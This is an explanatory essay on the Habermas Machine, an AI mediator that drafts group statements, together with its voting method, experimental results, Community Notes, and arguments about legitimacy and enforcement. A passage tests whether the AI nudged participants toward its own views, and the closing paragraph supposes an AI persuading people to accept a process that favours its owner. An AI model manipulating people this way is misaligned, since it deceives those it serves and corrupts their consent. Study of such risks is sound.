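Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works like a mediator who meets each side privately. For each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, the procedure is roughly as follows:

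1. Each member of a group of about five people privately writes an opinion, with an average length of 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier groups rated highly.
3. A second, smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a few winning statements.
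5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it.
7. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank those too.
8. The participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The whole process takes about 15 minutes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a later essay about the system, reports that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 raised people's endorsement of the statements the most. The system also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given instructions but no special training for the task. Learning from what earlier participants had endorsed apparently mattered more than general ability, though today's models are far stronger than either.

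### The vote with three people

Suppose three people are discussing the voting age, and the system has drafted three statements. X supports lowering it to 16 now, Y supports trying this in local elections first, and Z supports keeping it at 18. The second model predicts these rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Z | Y | X |
| Chloe | Y | X | Z |

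The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Ben and Chloe prefer Y to X, and Amira and Chloe prefer Y to Z, so Y wins by beating each of the others two votes to one. Counting only first choices would produce a three-way tie.

The method also prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote. If the language model had written two nearly identical versions of Y, one of them would still win.

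Sometimes no statement beats all the others. If Amira ranks them X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X and Chloe ranks them Z, X, Y, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. In a larger group, some of these majorities are usually bigger than others, and with three statements the Schulze method in effect ignores the smallest one. Here all three are equal, so the method can only declare a tie, and a cleverer system couldn't find the group's collective favourite because there isn't one.

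The result also depends on accurate predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that Chloe has the same ranking as Amira, X beats the other two, and the group receives a one-sided statement instead of a compromise. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views.

People can also try to manipulate the vote when they rank the real statements. With the rankings in the table, Amira gets Y, her second choice. If she pretends to like Y least, Z beats Y, Y still beats X and X still beats Z, which produces a tie. If the system breaks ties at random, each statement has a one-in-three chance of winning. On average, she gains from this if her preference for X over Y is stronger than her preference for Y over Z. Tessler and colleagues' participants had little reason to try this,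 because nothing depended on the result.

### Tests against human mediators

The study included 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with humans, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the AI's. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

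This is a modest lead over amateur mediators. The experiment also left out the round of critiques, in which a good mediator might have done better. The AI's statements were longer, at 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

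The AI's speed may matter more than the quality of its statements. It produced a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. No human could combine a thousand written opinions in an afternoon. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables' statements in two further stages. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. Nobody knows whether a final text meant to win approval from 1,000 people would say anything substantial or be short and bland. A human organiser could also run the same software and edit its drafts, so even success at this scale would not make AI decisively superhuman at mediation.

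### What the critiques added

In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had put more work into it. To check this, Tessler and colleagues had 50 more groups write critiques, then rank statements generated with and without those critiques. People ranked the statements generated with the critiques higher.

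This result supports Hayek. The system already had a paragraph from each person and a model trained to predict that person's preferences, but it still did better after asking them again. People apparently did not know what they would object to in a statement until they saw it, or at least had not said.

The critiques also gave minority opinions more weight in the statements. On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority view. The researchers converted the texts into numbers that represent their meaning and estimated that minority opinions had a weight of 29% in the original statements and 36% in the revised ones.

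### Whether the groups became less divided

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group that splits three to two scores 20 percentage points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. After using the system, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. That is roughly the average gain if five groups each split three to two and one person in one of them joined the majority. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

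Agreement did not increase in 75 groups that rated one another's opinions without a mediator, so reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this change. But opinions also converged in discussions where the group preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind.

People sometimes moved toward the minority's side. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, support grew for the initial majority's side in 29–32% and for the minority's side in 20–26%. Participants reported that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions and had not changed in 60%.

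### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of these participants came from an online research platform. To get a more representative sample, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. The recruits met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups. Agreement within the groups increased about as much as in the earlier experiments.

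On five questions, people in different groups also tended to move in the same direction.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is fairly strong for the first two changes and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change.

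The AI might have been pushing people toward its own opinions. The researchers checked whether group members moved further toward one side when their group's statements leaned further that way, and found no clear link. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a study of this size could have missed a weak link. The result also doesn't rule out subtler influence, such as which arguments the AI left out.

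The assembly lacked much of what real ones include. No experts gave evidence, the system could not check facts, and the researchers had removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The participants never spoke to one another. Private writing may make people more honest, but it gives them little chance to build trust. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the results but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democracy. For a peace process, those relationships may matter more than the wording of a statement. Stanford's online deliberation platform preserves more of this human contact, because people discuss the issues in small groups while software moderates. In a 2023 study, participants rated those discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators.

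### Community Notes

X, the social network, uses a different way of finding agreement among people who disagree. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X does not simply publish the notes with the most votes. In simplified form, its algorithm assumes that

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

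The algorithm estimates the viewpoints from the ratings alone, by finding which people tend to like the same notes. If a note is popular mostly with raters who share its viewpoint, the last term accounts for its high ratings, so its helpfulness score stays low. X shows a note only if this score is high enough.

Suppose 90 raters lean one way and 10 lean the other. The first note pleases all of the 90 and none of the 10. The second pleases 63 of the 90 and 7 of the 10. The first wins a simple vote by 90 to 70. But if the algorithm gives the two sides equal weight, the second scores higher, because it pleases 70% of each side, while the first pleases 100% of one and 0% of the other, an average of 50%.

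X acts on the result and can show a note under a post even if the post's author objects. Community Notes is therefore closer to a real decision than the Habermas Machine's statements. But the decision is small, and agreement across viewpoints does not guarantee that a note is true. An accurate note on a very divisive subject may never appear because one side always rejects it.

AI can also help write the notes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* cites early evidence that a tool similar to the Habermas Machine can improve them. In July 2025, X began a trial in which AI programs wrote notes and human raters still decided which ones to show, much as people decide whether to approve what the Habermas Machine drafts.

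### From a shared text to a settlement

The Habermas Machine can compute a text that people with different views will endorse, at least in small groups and on ordinary political questions. It uses only quantifiable information, since opinions and critiques are text. This is evidence against the broad claim that agreement cannot be computed. But the participants supplied the information voluntarily, corrected the drafts and chose the winning draft, so the system did not compute the agreement without their help.

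Endorsing a statement also doesn't commit anyone to anything. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, rather than because they share its view. Two towns could both endorse a statement that a new waste site should go where it does the least harm, and still disagree about which town that is.

Conflicts of interest are harder to settle than differences of opinion. Suppose two groups want the same piece of land, worth 100, and fighting over it would cost each of them 30. If both know they have an even chance of winning, each can expect 20 from fighting (0.5 × 100 − 30). Any division that gives each side more than 20 is better for both than a fight, and a mediator could help them find one.

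Now suppose each side believes it has a 90% chance of winning. Each expects 60 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both that much. A forecast that both sides trusted might help, though a well-written statement would not. If the forecast convinced them that their chances were even, a deal would become possible again. An AI that forecasts as well as the best humans could be useful, provided neither side suspects it of working for the other.

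Reaching an agreement does not ensure that people will keep it. Two fishing towns may sign a limit on their catch, but each could still earn an extra 10 by secretly exceeding it. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine must be more than 40 to make cheating unprofitable on average (40 × 0.25 = 10). An AI could recommend the fine and help detect cheating, but the towns would have to let the inspectors in and pay the fines.

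### Accepting the process in advance

People can accept a decision they took no part in if they accept the procedure, as they do with rulings from courts and arbitrators and sometimes with the result of a lottery. Levine, in *Can AI solve "wicked problems"?*, suggests that an AI system is more like a social institution, such as a market or a body of law, than a brain, because it combines the contributions of a great many people according to rules. If so, people might come to accept its answers to disputed questions as they accept those of other institutions.

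People already accept some important decisions made by algorithms. In the early 2000s, many Americans thought the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair to some patients. After public consultations and many rounds of feedback, a new algorithm weighed ten factors. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* reports that doctors' and patients' groups widely praised the change, though it took 20 years. The algorithm can now rank patients without a new consultation for each kidney, because people had a say in its rules. Pournaras and colleagues describe similar evidence from cities such as Aarau in Switzerland, where new methods of counting votes gave more voters a project they had voted for and made the results more legitimate.

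These examples seem to answer the strongest form of the argument from legitimacy. People need not take part in every decision, and a machine can make some decisions for them if they have accepted its role. But the examples also support a weaker form, because that acceptance came from people's earlier participation. People can also inspect the rules for allocating kidneys and counting votes, whereas nobody can fully explain why a language model produced one wording rather than another. The Habermas Machine's voting rule is public, but study participants never saw the predicted rankings it combined. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* suggests letting people see and correct these predictions.

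People who agree in advance to accept a decision may not keep their word if they lose badly. In the dispute over land, suppose the two sides agree to let an AI award all of it to one of them. Before the decision, each side expects 50, much more than the 20 it expects from fighting. But the loser then has nothing and could still expect 20 from a fight. It will keep its word only if it values the process, its reputation or future cooperation at more than 20, or if someone can enforce the decision. The Habermas Machine has not been tested in this situation, because none of its participants stood to lose anything.

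An AI that is good at changing minds could also talk people into accepting a process that favours the AI's owner, so their acceptance would be poor evidence that the process was fair. Levine worries that people will accept AI's answers because they are instant and cheap, and will lose the value of making decisions for themselves.
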